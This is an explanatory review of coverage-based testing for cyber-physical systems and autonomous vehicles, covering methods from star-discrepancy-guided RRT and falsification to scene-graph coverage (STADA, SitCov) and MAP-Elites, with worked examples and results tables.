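Dang and Nahhal (2009), in *Coverage-guided test generation for continuous and hybrid systems*, measure coverage by the states that the tests visit. In each mode, the continuous values stay within a box $B$, and $k$ visited points should fill that box evenly. The star discrepancy measures how far they are from doing so:

$$D^*(P, B) = \sup_{J} \left| \frac{\text{points of } P \text{ in } J}{k} - \frac{\mathrm{vol}(J)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)} \right|,$$

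where $J$ ranges over all boxes inside $B$ that share its lower corner. Each of these boxes should contain a share of the points equal to its share of the volume, and the star discrepancy is the largest difference between the two.

In one dimension, let $B$ be the interval from 0 to 1. For the points 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the worst case is the interval from 0 to 0.4, which contains all the points but only 40% of the length, so the score is 0.6. For 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, the share of points and the share of length differ by at most 1/8 in any interval starting at 0. For example, the interval from 0 to 1/8 has 25% of the points and 12.5% of the length. In Dang and Nahhal's example in a square, 100 random points score 0.1 and 100 Halton points score 0.05.

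Coverage is one minus the star discrepancy, averaged over the set of modes $Q$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(P) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \bigl(1 - D^*(P_q, B_q)\bigr).$$

With a single mode, the two sets of four points have coverage of 0.4 and 0.875.

Dispersion measures only gaps, but star discrepancy also rises when points crowd together, so an extra test can lower coverage. Adding a point at 0.1 to the four evenly spread points puts two of the five in the first eighth of the interval. The star discrepancy rises to 0.4 − 0.125 = 0.275, and coverage drops from 0.875 to 0.725, although the tester has lost no information. Coverage measured this way is not monotone, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply.

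The box may also include states that the system can't reach. If a system never gets past 0.4, all its tests land in the first 40% of the interval, and the star discrepancy can't fall below 0.6. The points 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would then have the best possible score. Testers rarely know exactly which states are reachable, so they can't tell whether a coverage of 0.4 comes from weak tests or from the limits of the system.

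### gRRT: growing a tree towards neglected states

Dang and Nahhal's algorithm, gRRT, is a guided version of the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), which LaValle introduced in 1998 for planning the movements of robots. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites nine studies that used such trees to look for failures. The nodes of the tree are visited states, and each branch is an input that takes the system from one state to the next. The tree starts from the system's initial state and grows in rounds:

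1. Pick a mode at random, with probabilities proportional to the modes' star discrepancies, so that poorly covered modes come up more often.
2. Pick a part of that mode's box, favouring parts where a new point would even out the distribution, and draw a random goal state there.
3. Find a state in the tree that is close to the goal. If the two are in different modes, their distance is an estimate of the path length through the switches between them.
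4. Try several inputs from that state for one time step and keep the one that brings the system closest to the goal.
5. Add the new state to the tree, along with any states it can switch to, and update the star discrepancy.

The goal need not be reachable, because it only sets the direction in which the tree grows. The path from the initial state to any node is a test.

Exact star discrepancy takes too long to compute in every round, so the algorithm divides $B$ into smaller boxes and computes a lower and an upper bound. These boxes also guide the choice of goal. For a small box $b$, let $b^-$ be the box that reaches from the lower corner of $B$ to the lower corner of $b$, and $b^+$ the one that reaches to the upper corner of $b$. Let $\Delta$ be the number of points in a box minus the number it should have for its volume. One term in the weight of $b$ is then

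$$\xi(b) = \frac{1 - \Delta(b^+)/k}{1 - \Delta(b^-)/k}.$$

If the interval is cut in half, the points 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the earlier example all fall in the left half. That half should have two points but has four, so its $\xi = (1 - 2/4)/1 = 0.5$. For the right half, $b^+$ is the whole interval, which has the right number of points, and $b^-$ is the overfull left half, so $\xi = 1/(1 - 2/4) = 2$. If the weight consisted of this term alone, the next goal would lie in the empty right half with a probability of 2/2.5, or 80%. The full weight has two more terms, which are meant to reduce the upper bound, and the user sets the balance between all three.

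Dang and Nahhal compared gRRT with plain RRT on randomly generated linear systems, letting each visit 50,000 states. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the star discrepancy.

| Continuous variables | gRRT | Plain RRT |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.451–0.457 | 0.546–0.555 |
| 5 | 0.462–0.531 | 0.650–0.742 |
| 10 | 0.540–0.696 | 0.780–0.904 |

gRRT covers the states better in every row. The values are still very high for 50,000 points, perhaps because large parts of each box were out of reach. The tool also handled a system with 100 variables in 71 minutes on a 1.4 GHz processor, but a precise estimate of coverage was too expensive for more than ten variables, so that result is about speed only.

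In a model of a car with 100 modes, guidance improved coverage when the car could jump between distant modes, but made little difference when it could switch only between neighbouring ones. The guided version didn't always visit more modes, because it could also raise the average by spreading points better within modes it had already visited.

These comparisons measure coverage but not how many failures each method finds. Dang and Nahhal also found failures in a collision-avoidance system, in which aircraft that come too close together each turn by 90 degrees, fly a half circle and resume their course. With eight aircraft and some wind, gRRT found a collision within 50,000 states and ten minutes. They report no run of plain RRT on this system, so we can't tell whether the better coverage helped. They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the system, gRRT comes arbitrarily close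 to any reachable state with a probability that approaches 1 as the tree grows. The proof also works for goals picked uniformly at random, so it doesn't show that the guidance helps.

### Falsification and where it gets stuck

Falsification is a search for an input that breaks one particular requirement. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how signals behave over time. An example is "the speed $v$ stays below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds". The robustness of a run is its margin:

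$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20} \bigl(120 - v(t)\bigr).$$

If the requirement is that speed always stays within 120 mph, a run with a top speed of 113 mph has a robustness of 7, and one that reaches 124 mph has a robustness of −4. A negative value means the run broke the requirement. "Always" takes the minimum robustness over time, and "at some point" takes the maximum. Joining two requirements with "and" takes the smaller of their robustness values, and joining them with "or" takes the larger. Engineers can therefore derive robustness mechanically from a written requirement and use it as a fitness function, which falsification minimises until it turns negative.

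The search can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the input raises the robustness although a very different input would break the requirement. It can also get stuck where small changes don't affect the robustness. This happens with requirements about gears, which take only the values 1 to 4, because a small change in throttle usually leaves the robustness the same. Ernst and Fejlek found that CMA-ES, a popular algorithm that draws tests from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best ones, almost always stopped immediately on such a requirement.

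Combining requirements can make a violation harder to find. On a requirement about engine speed, CMA-ES found a violation from 12 of 50 random starts. Ernst and Fejlek then used "and" to add a requirement about vehicle speed. The input that had broken the original requirement also broke the combined one, but CMA-ES no longer found a violation from any start. Different units can cause this. If a run stays 20 mph within one limit and 300 rpm within the other, its robustness is 20, the smaller of the two margins, and bringing the engine closer to its limit doesn't change that number.

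Maximising coverage can move a search out of such places, and a requirement can be used to decide which states to favour. Dang and Dreossi (2013) combined the two in *Falsifying Oscillation Properties of Parametric Biological Models* by biasing the goals of gRRT. They were looking for changes that would stop a model of a biological cycle from oscillating, so they favoured goals at the point where the model leaves its cycle.

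### Alternating exploration with falsification

Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues abandoned state coverage in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (2017). They argue that testers may be unable to determine the system's state in an industrial model with many components. Some states may also be difficult or impossible to reach, and an algorithm that seeks out neglected regions can waste much of its time on them.

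They cover the inputs instead. They divide the input space into $l$ equal cells, count the cells $N_c$ that contain at least one test, and define coverage as

$$H = \frac{\log N_c}{\log l}.$$

In one of their benchmarks, a test sets the angle of the accelerator pedal between 0 and 40 at ten points in time. Dividing the resulting ten-dimensional space into cells with sides of length 4 gives $10^{10}$ cells. A thousand tests, each in a different cell, give $H = 3/10$, although they occupy only one cell in ten million. The logarithm keeps the figure readable when there are billions of cells, but a coverage of 0.3 does not mean that the tests occupy 30% of them.

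This measure brings back the problem of inputs that all lead to similar states, and the method relies on robustness to draw the search away from them. It starts with random tests. When a region has enough tests (100 in the pedal benchmark), the method cuts it in two along one axis, at the place that best separates tests of below-average robustness from the rest. It then sends new tests to region $i$ with probability

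$$P_i = w\,P_i^{\text{rob}} + (1 - w)\,P_i^{\text{cov}}.$$

Here $P_i^{\text{cov}}$ is proportional to $1 - H_i$, and $P_i^{\text{rob}}$ is inversely proportional to a value somewhat below the region's average robustness. Suppose region A has a coverage of 0.4 and a robustness value of 2, and region B has 0.2 and 6. Region A would get 43% of new tests using coverage alone and 75% using robustness alone. With $w = 0.5$, the setting used for both public benchmarks, it gets 59%. New tests go only into empty cells, and regions with an unusually low result get extra tests.

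After a set time, CMA-ES takes over, starting from the tests with the lowest robustness. If it also fails to break the requirement, exploration resumes. The table shows how many runs of each method broke the requirement within the time limit.

| Method | Engine air-to-fuel ratio | Automatic gearbox | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, then CMA-ES | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 with large cells, 1 of 4 with small cells |
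| CMA-ES alone | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Random sampling | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| S-TaLiRo (simulated annealing) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |

On the engine benchmark, the combined method found a violation in 2,101 to 2,891 seconds, while CMA-ES alone ran for 5,000 seconds without finding one. One of the random runs happened to find one after 268 seconds. Adimoolam and colleagues had narrowed the input ranges of both public benchmarks to make the requirements harder to violate.

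The gain over CMA-ES alone is clear in the first two columns, but it may come from better starting points rather than from coverage. A run with $w = 1$, which would choose regions by robustness alone, could have distinguished these explanations, but Adimoolam and colleagues do not report one.

The fuel cell, an industrial model from Toyota, took one to two minutes to simulate, so the 45-minute limit left time for only a few dozen tests. Random sampling succeeded as often as the combined method, though it took longer on average. Shrinking the side of each cell to a fifth cut the successes from three to one, apparently because exploration then spent more time next to places it had already tested. Adimoolam and colleagues proved that the method will eventually find any failure that survives small changes to the input, as long as the system responds continuously and the cells are small enough,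 but here smaller cells led to fewer successes within the time limit.

### Covering what the system does

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Coverage Explorer*, returned to covering states. The user chooses the quantities that matter, such as a car's position, and each visited state $y$ contributes a bell curve of area 1 centred on its values. The score is the area under the outline of all the curves:

$$S(Y) = \int_B \max_{y \in Y} \mathcal{N}(b;\, y, \sigma^2)\, db.$$

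Two states at 20 and 60 score about 2. A third at 25 raises the score only to 2.595, because its curve overlaps with the one at 20. Unlike coverage based on star discrepancy, this score never falls when a tester adds a test, and it has diminishing returns. But it depends on the width $\sigma$ of the curves, and Sheikhi and Bak report raw scores rather than percentages.

To reach neglected states, their tool first learns a linear approximation of the system from simulations. It then picks a target in a thinly covered area, uses the approximation to compute inputs that should take the system there, and runs the real simulation with those inputs. It scored about 2,450 on a simple car model, where the better of random testing and a falsification tool scored about 300. The corresponding scores were about 5,500 and 2,300 on a collision-avoidance system for drones, and 490 and 360 on the gearbox.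 The comparison with falsification is hardly fair, because on the car model the falsification tool had to violate the requirement that neither coordinate is ever zero, and the car starts at the origin. Sheikhi and Bak also don't report how many failures each method found.

Ernst and Fejlek object that tests can visit every state without trying every behaviour. For the point on a line, one requirement might be that no run both rises above 6 and falls to −6. To break it, a run has to go out to one side and then cross back to the other. RRT soon fills the middle with branches, so when it picks a goal there, it extends one of those instead of a branch coming back from 6. In ten campaigns, RRT never broke this requirement.

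The Output Space Exploration algorithm keeps a library of complete runs. In each round it draws one, two or three random targets, each an output value at a certain time, and picks the run that passes closest to them. It changes about half of that run's input values at random, simulates the new input from start to finish and adds the result to the library. Runs with unusual outputs are closest to a large share of the possible targets, so the algorithm picks them more often, an effect known as the Voronoi bias. If one target is at 6 and a later one is at −6, it tends to pick runs that come close to crossing from one to the other.

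Ernst and Fejlek used 74 requirements for three systems, some taken directly from an annual competition for verification tools, and ran ten campaigns per method. The table lists the number of successes, so the maximum for the point's 16 requirements is 160.

| Method | Point on a line (of 160) | Gearbox (of 400) | Five cars in a line (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random inputs | 34 | 237 | 36 |
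| Random inputs, mostly simple | 147 | 359 | 179 |
| RRT | 44 | 190 | 8 |
| Random changes to the previous run | 71 | 343 | 116 |
| Output Space Exploration | 143 | 385 | 175 |
| Hill climbing on robustness | 160 | 382 | 129 |

Output Space Exploration and the method in the fourth row change inputs in the same way and differ only in how they pick the run to change. The gains of 72, 42 and 59 successes are therefore good evidence that coverage itself can help find failures.

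The method in the second row can do as well without measuring coverage. It relies on a good guess about which inputs cause failures, favouring extreme values, such as full throttle or none, and signals that change only a few times. It misses failures that need more unusual inputs. On the engine-speed requirement where CMA-ES did poorly, simple inputs never triggered a failure, while Output Space Exploration found one in six campaigns out of ten.

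Hill climbing, which keeps a change if the robustness doesn't rise, did best on the point, where it needed about 2,900 simulations in total for all 16 requirements. It did much worse on the cars. It also needs a separate search for each requirement. A coverage campaign runs without using the requirements, so testers can check the same 10,000 runs against all of them, including any they write later.

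Someone has to choose what to cover, as with the weights discussed earlier. With one target per round, exploring the gearbox by vehicle speed gave 376 successes, but exploring it by gear gave 339, which was no better than making random changes without coverage.

### Coverage inside the controller

When the controller contains a neural network, testers can also cover the network itself. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Measuring it takes little computation and requires no list of scenarios. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on this and similar measures, the earliest from 2017. They write that researchers assume higher coverage makes errors more likely to surface, but they list the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing among the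 open challenges.

Neuron coverage can miss failures because, like single-value coverage of road conditions, it ignores combinations. Suppose one neuron in a braking controller responds to pedestrians and another to rain. Testing with a pedestrian in dry weather and an empty road in the rain activates both neurons, but misses a failure that requires a pedestrian in the rain. Raising neuron coverage can also mislead testers, because an unrealistic image may activate neurons that no real road scene would.

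Neuron coverage is practical because testers can compute it without knowing the correct answer for an input. Guo and colleagues describe using it to choose which images from a large unlabelled collection to label by hand. Whether this works better than choosing at random depends on the same uncertain link between coverage and errors.

Parameter coverage, one of the measures in de Gelder and colleagues' review, applies to the rules a car uses to make decisions. A path planner might, for example, give one weight to comfort and another to progress. A test covers a weight if changing the weight would change the test's outcome. Engineers know what each weight is for, so they can tell from an uncovered weight which trade-off no test has exercised. Checking this takes at least one extra simulation for each weight in each test, which is practical for a planner with a dozen weights but not for a neural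 network with millions.

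## STADA and scene graphs: covering situations and driving rules

All these measures turn a test into numbers, such as a walking speed, a vehicle's position or a neuron's activation. These numbers can leave out how the things in a scene are related. Suppose a pedestrian crosses at 1.5 m/s, the car is 28 m away, and there is one parked lorry. If the lorry is on the far side of the road, the pedestrian is visible from the car throughout. If it is at the kerb between the car and the pedestrian, it hides the pedestrian until they step out. A grid over walking speed, distance and number of lorries puts both tests in the same cell.

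The tester could add the lorry's coordinates, but positions aren't always enough. Proma and Alexander (2023) give the example of a courier robot facing two people with a sheet of glass between them. The robot may recognise both people but mistake the transparent glass for a gap and drive into it. Two people standing just as far apart without the glass would be harmless.

### Scenes as graphs

A scene graph records relations directly. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026), a paper on finding scenarios in recorded drives, defines a scene graph in the usual way, with a node for each object and edges for the spatial relationships between objects. The graph of the crossing has nodes for the car, the pedestrian and the lorry. An edge labelled "hides" runs from the lorry to the pedestrian in only one of the two scenes.

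Two scenes count as the same if their nodes can be paired so that the types match and every relation in one graph has a counterpart in the other. A scene with a blue car ahead and a red car on the left equals one with the colours swapped, unless colour is part of the type. The graph also leaves out exact distances. If "near" means 10 to 16 m, cars at 11 m and 15 m give the same graph, while a car at 17 m gives a different one. The graph contains only the relations someone chose to record, so without "hides" the lorry scenes could become identical again.

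S3C (Woodlief, Toledo, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2024) measures coverage by converting what the car senses into scene graphs, so testers can see which spatial arrangements a data set contains. In a simulation study of cars that drive by camera, S3C distinguished the classes of input that cause failures better than existing techniques did.

*PhysCov* (2023) takes a more geometric approach, combining sensor readings with a calculation of where the car could physically go, given its speed and dynamics. If the calculation covers the next two seconds, a car at 50 km/h could reach a wall 20 m ahead but not one 60 m away, so only the nearer wall counts. PhysCov then simplifies the shape of the relevant region and counts tests with the same simplified shape as one. The shape doesn't record what an object is, so a child and a post could look alike.

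### From a driving rule to a set of tests

S3C looks at individual scenes, but many driving rules concern the order of events. STADA, a test generator for simulated cars, extends the idea to scenarios. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, start from rules such as this one about overtaking a bicycle:

$$(\text{behind} \land \text{safe} \land \mathbf{F}\,\text{in front}) \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\text{safe}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{in front}).$$

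$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point", $\mathbf{X}$ "at the next step" and $\mathbf{U}$ "until". If the car is behind a bicycle at a safe distance and later in front of it, the car has to keep a safe distance until it is in front. The precondition is before the arrow, and the postcondition is after it.

The car can satisfy this rule by overtaking at a safe distance or by never overtaking, in which case the precondition is false and the rule holds automatically. A thousand runs in which the car stays behind the bicycle would therefore produce no violations, but also no evidence about whether it overtakes safely. Covering preconditions is necessary for finding failures, because a test that doesn't meet a rule's precondition can't reveal a violation of that rule.

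Some preconditions can come about in several ways. For example, the rule about following a moving vehicle too closely has a precondition with three conditions: the car is too close to the other vehicle, in the same lane, and behind it. These must not all be true at one step and must all be true at the next. Of the eight possible combinations of true and false, seven have at least one false condition, so there are seven possible starts.

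| Too close? | Same lane? | Behind? | Conditions that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 |
| No | No | No | 3 |

In the first row, the car catches up with a slower vehicle. In the second, the other vehicle may cut in just ahead, leaving the car much less time to react. A test set in which the car only catches up with other vehicles would not cover the second situation.

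The simulation runs at 20 steps per second, so all the changes must happen within 0.05 seconds. Saha and colleagues consider four of the seven starts physically possible, including all three single changes, which their simulations produced.

STADA turns a precondition into tests as follows:

1. It splits every "A or B" into three separate cases: only A, only B, or both.
2. For each case, it draws graphs of the road users involved. Each edge has a relation and a time label, such as "behind, initially" or "ahead, eventually". STADA discards impossible graphs and duplicates.
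3. It builds a starting scene that satisfies the initial relations.
4. It plans routes towards the later relations. Among the candidate paths, it repeatedly picks the one that is furthest on average from those already chosen.
5. It runs the simulation. Other vehicles slow down when they are ahead of the car and speed up when they are behind, so that they stay close enough to interact.
6. It converts the run into scene graphs and checks whether the precondition came true.

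The user limits the number of road users, which also sets the level of detail. If a rule mentions a vehicle "to the left of or behind" the car, each vehicle can have either relation, both or neither. One vehicle gives four candidates, two give 16 and three give 64, before STADA removes the unsuitable ones.

The finest of STADA's three coverage measures counts the distinct ways the preconditions were met in the simulations. Another counts cases in which exactly one condition changed, because a fault linked to one condition can go unnoticed if several always change together. The coarsest measures only whether each precondition came true at least once.

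### STADA's results

Saha and colleagues used eight rules derived from Virginia's traffic law, plus a relaxed version of one of them. They tested two neural-network drivers, InterFuser and TransFuser++, in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two baselines placed vehicles at random, one with the same number as STADA and the other with ten times as many. A third, ScenicNL, used a language model to write the simulation code from a description of the rule.

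| Method | Ways of meeting preconditions, of 15 | Preconditions met at least once, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| STADA | 12 | 7 |
| Random, ten times as many vehicles | 5 | 4 |
| Random, same number of vehicles | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| ScenicNL | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

Where a cell has two numbers, the result depended on the driver. STADA needed about 10 to 12 simulations to pass the best baseline's final coverage. Adding vehicles at random helped less than planning where they should go. Crowded roads sometimes left no room to change lanes.

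The language-model baseline, ScenicNL, was weak. It used an old version of GPT-4, prompted once per rule, and only three of the eight programs compiled. ScenicNL had 36 runs against 80 for STADA, and Saha and colleagues counted the missing simulations as empty.

The total of 15 also favours STADA slightly. One rule originally required two vehicles to reach a junction within the same 0.05-second step, and no method produced this. Saha and colleagues added a version that allowed more time, which only STADA covered. Without that version, STADA's lead would be 11 to 5 out of 14. Eight of the 15 cases come from two almost identical rules, about following an ordinary vehicle and following an emergency vehicle. STADA covered seven of these eight, missing only the emergency-vehicle case in which several conditions change at once.

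No method produced an overtaking manoeuvre in the opposing lane. STADA planned the route, but the drivers had not learned to overtake this way and stayed behind the other vehicle. Coverage can therefore stay below 100% because the car drives cautiously, although Alexander and colleagues require that 100% coverage be achievable. The car would break the overtaking rule only if a later version of its software began to overtake.

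The experiment didn't measure how many violations each method found. It also used only one town, in clear midday weather. A set of tests could reach full coverage by these measures without including rain.

### The SitCov experiment

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) presents SitCov, which generates encounters between a car and one other vehicle at a T-junction in CARLA. There are 12 ways for their paths to cross and eight properties of the weather and road surface with six levels each, giving $12 \times 6^8$, or about 20 million, combinations. SitCov counts how often each single value has come up and makes the rarer values more likely in the next test, without trying to cover every combination. Tahir and Alexander also counted failures.

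The car used one camera and an object detector to decide when to brake. Tahir and Alexander compared SitCov with random generation. For each method, they ran 100 tests without seeded faults and 100 with each of three seeded faults. Each method produced 30 collisions without seeded faults. The table gives the extra collisions with each fault.

| Seeded fault | Random | SitCov |
|---|---|---|
| The car ignores a vehicle unless it is 95% certain | 39 | 28 |
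| The car ignores a vehicle that isn't in the centre of the image | 24 | 21 |
| The car ignores a vehicle until it is extremely close | 10 | 7 |

Random generation did better in every row, but the differences are small. Even the largest, 69 collisions in total against 58, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the methods were equally good. Tahir and Alexander conclude that the two reveal faults about equally well, as Hawkins and Alexander found with simpler road maps. As with random and Halton tests, neither method is designed to seek out dangerous situations, so their failure rates should be similar. The count also doesn't show whether one method found more kinds of failure.

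Tahir and Alexander argue that SitCov makes it easier to tell which encounters are hard for the car. It tested all 12 encounters more evenly than random generation, which tested some so rarely that their measured failure rate was 100%. They also found that collisions became more common as water collected on the road, which disturbed the camera image. Lower friction had little effect, so the car's main weakness was detecting the other vehicle rather than stopping in time.

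SitCov has a modest diagnostic advantage over random generation. Tahir and Alexander warn that random generation could test one encounter only once in 100 runs. If all 12 encounters are equally likely, the chance that at least one of them comes up no more than once is about 2%. SitCov spreads its runs evenly, but that still gives only about eight per encounter. If four out of eight fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The finding about friction also appeared in the random tests.

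*Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) is more favourable to coverage, reporting a strong correlation between its measures of diversity and coverage and the number of bugs detected in simulated driving. But such correlations can mislead, because a larger set of tests usually has both higher coverage and more failures. Tahir and Alexander's comparison at equal testing effort is a more direct test of whether a tester should maximise coverage. It shows no increase in failures found, though it includes only one junction, one simple car and one way of spreading tests.

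### Finding gaps in recorded traffic

Graphs can also show what a simulation leaves out. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, compared 17,000 recorded scenes from six US cities with 2,050 scenes from CARLA. Their graphs connect road users by four relations: leading, following, neighbouring and opposite. The relations follow the lanes, so a vehicle around a bend can still be "leading" even if it isn't straight ahead. The program omits edges that others imply. With three cars in a row, for example, it links each car to the next but not the first to the last.

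Mühlenstädt and Bause drew 18 small graphs of common situations and searched for them inside the larger graphs. A real scene with a dozen vehicles matches "lead vehicle with a neighbour" if any three of them form that pattern.

| Situation | Share of real scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at a junction (a lead vehicle leaves the lane) | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Opposing traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
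| One vehicle following another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |

The comparison shows that the cut-out is nearly missing from the simulation. A yes-or-no measure would count it as covered in both data sets, since 0.3% of 2,050 scenes is about six. Even common patterns had gaps, as simulated neighbours of a lead vehicle rarely drove at 12 to 15 m/s, although real ones often did.

The 18 patterns matched only 62% of the graph nodes overall, so many road users fitted none of them. To avoid listing patterns by hand, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. During training, the network had to give almost the same numbers for two copies of a graph, each with small random changes to speeds and distances and about 10% of its edges removed. This makes the network less sensitive to details, possibly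 including important ones, since a removed edge might be the one between the car and an oncoming lorry. Mühlenstädt and Bause don't test whether scenes with similar numbers also lead to the same driving failures.

Measuring what recorded traffic covers requires labels, which are expensive to produce. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to predict the labels from data that the car's perception software has already computed. The paper takes 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, from a large US study of human driving. Its data are 90,000 scenes from a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A mostly automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them to provide the ground truth. A vision-language model learned from some of these and labelled the other 80,000, on which Yildiz and colleagues trained and checked SCOUT.

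| Method | F1 score | Time per scene | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | – | 10–15 minutes | – |
| Vision-language model | 0.84 | 69.4 s | 42.7 GB |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7.3 s | 1.6 GB |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of predicted conflicts that are correct, with recall, the share of actual conflicts that the model finds. SCOUT is almost as accurate as its teacher and nearly ten times faster. But it also learns the teacher's mistakes, and the expert tool's labels may contain errors.

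Even a low error rate can distort coverage, because one false alarm is enough to mark a conflict as covered. Suppose a conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes, but the model wrongly reports it in one scene out of 10,000. The data set would then seem to contain nine examples. False alarms are a bigger problem for rare conflicts, which testers most need to know about. It would be safer to use SCOUT to find possible examples of a rare conflict and have a person confirm at least one before counting the conflict as covered.

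### Coarse and fine classes

Classifying scenes requires choosing which differences to keep. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* notes that the meaning of a scene depends on the task. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues explain in *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* that users can adjust the precision of the graph generator behind STADA's checks.

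The number of classes rises quickly as the graph records more detail. If three other vehicles are on the road and the graph records only how each relates to the car, four possible relations give 20 classes. Distinguishing three distances raises this to 364, and distinguishing four types of vehicle as well raises it to 19,600. Recording relations among the three vehicles would add still more.

Coverage is useless for choosing tests when scene classes are too coarse or too fine. If all scenes fall into one class, any single test achieves 100% coverage. If every scene is its own class, any 100 tests cover 100 classes, so coverage can't distinguish a good set of tests from a bad one.

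Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on a single collection of simulated drives. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, their paper, arranges features in a tree, so that some features apply only under certain conditions. For example, suppose a junction has three optional features, such as oncoming traffic, and a single-lane road has two others. The junction gives $2^3 = 8$ classes and the road $2^2 = 4$, for a total of 12. Combining all five features freely with both types of road would give 64 classes, including many that make no sense.

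They recorded 100 five-minute simulations in CARLA and analysed each one from the viewpoint of every vehicle. This produced 113,767 segments, or 1,104 hours of driving. Coverage depended heavily on which features they included.

| Features in the classification | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in different conditions | over 90% |
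| Behaviour of other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The drives are the same in every row. A report giving only the first figure would suggest that testing was complete, but by the last figure, 3,702 classes were still unseen. Some of those may be impossible, because the tree doesn't check every combination of features. Others are missing because of the maps. Only one junction, on a small side road, had a yield sign, so the simulation never combined a yield sign with heavy traffic.

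The thresholds that define the features also matter. Schallau and colleagues count a segment as a junction if the car spends at least 80% of the time in one, and a pedestrian as crossing if the pedestrian is in the car's lane and at most 10 m ahead. A pedestrian who steps out 9 m ahead of a fast car can therefore fall into the same class as one who steps out 9 m ahead of a very slow car, although only the first may be in danger.

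One way to choose the level of detail is to start from the rule being tested, as STADA does. Its seven starting situations for following too closely come from the rule's three conditions rather than an arbitrary grid. This keeps the number of classes small, but it assumes that the rule includes everything that affects whether the car obeys it. Rain isn't part of the rule about following, yet it could stop the car from recognising the vehicle ahead.

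Test results can reveal such omissions. If some tests in a class pass and others fail, the class merges situations that the car handles differently, and the tester can look for the missing feature. This requires several tests per class, but recorded traffic supplies enough only for common situations. When Schallau and colleagues combined roads with other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three quarters of all segments. A tester could check those 15 thoroughly, but a class with only one segment can't show mixed results, even if it merges many different dangers.

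## DeepHyperion: filling a map of test features

Quality-diversity search, also called illumination search, can generate tests for situations that random or recorded drives seldom reach. The tester picks a few properties of a test, such as the number of turns in a road and the sharpness of its tightest turn, and uses them as the axes of a grid called a feature map. The search then looks for the most demanding test in each cell.

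An ordinary search would return one road, perhaps a long straight with a hairpin at the end. A feature map would also contain the hardest of the roads with many gentle turns, even if the car handled that road fairly well.

### MAP-Elites step by step

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. They developed it for design problems, such as finding the fastest robot of each height and weight. A tester can use it with a score that rises as the system under test gets into trouble:

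1. Create some tests at random.
2. Run each test and record its score and its features.
3. Put each test in the cell that matches its features. If several tests belong in one cell, keep only the one with the highest score.
4. Pick a filled cell at random and make a copy of its test with a small random change, called a mutation.
5. Run the copy. If its cell is empty or holds a test with a lower score, put the copy there.
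6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the test budget runs out.

Suppose a road with three turns scores 7, and a mutated copy has four turns and scores 5. A search for the single worst road would probably discard the copy. MAP-Elites keeps it if the cell for four turns is empty or holds a lower score. Mutating the four-turn road may later produce a three-turn road that scores 9 and replaces the original. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of some of their best designs, they found that the lineages often crossed several regions of the map. In the same experiment, which evolved small neural networks, MAP-Elites found a better single design than an algorithm that looked only for the best one.

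This trial and error is necessary because it is hard to build a test for a chosen cell, as Hawkins and Alexander found with their road maps. Mouret and Clune point out that if testers could do that, they could work through the cells one by one.

### Novelty search

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, drops the score and rewards only distance from earlier tests. If $b(x)$ is the list of a test's features and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ tests closest to it so far, its novelty is

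$$\mathrm{nov}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\bigl(b(x), b(x_i)\bigr).$$

Suppose the roads so far have 2, 3, 3 and 4 turns, and $k = 2$. Another road with 4 turns has a novelty of 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. A road with 9 turns has a novelty of 5.5, so the search would build on the 9-turn road, whether or not the car had trouble driving it.

Novelty search needs no grid, but it has to compare each new test with many old ones, while MAP-Elites only has to look up one cell. Mouret and Clune add that novelty search can rush to a sparse region, fill it, move on and later come back, which makes it hard to predict where the search effort will go.

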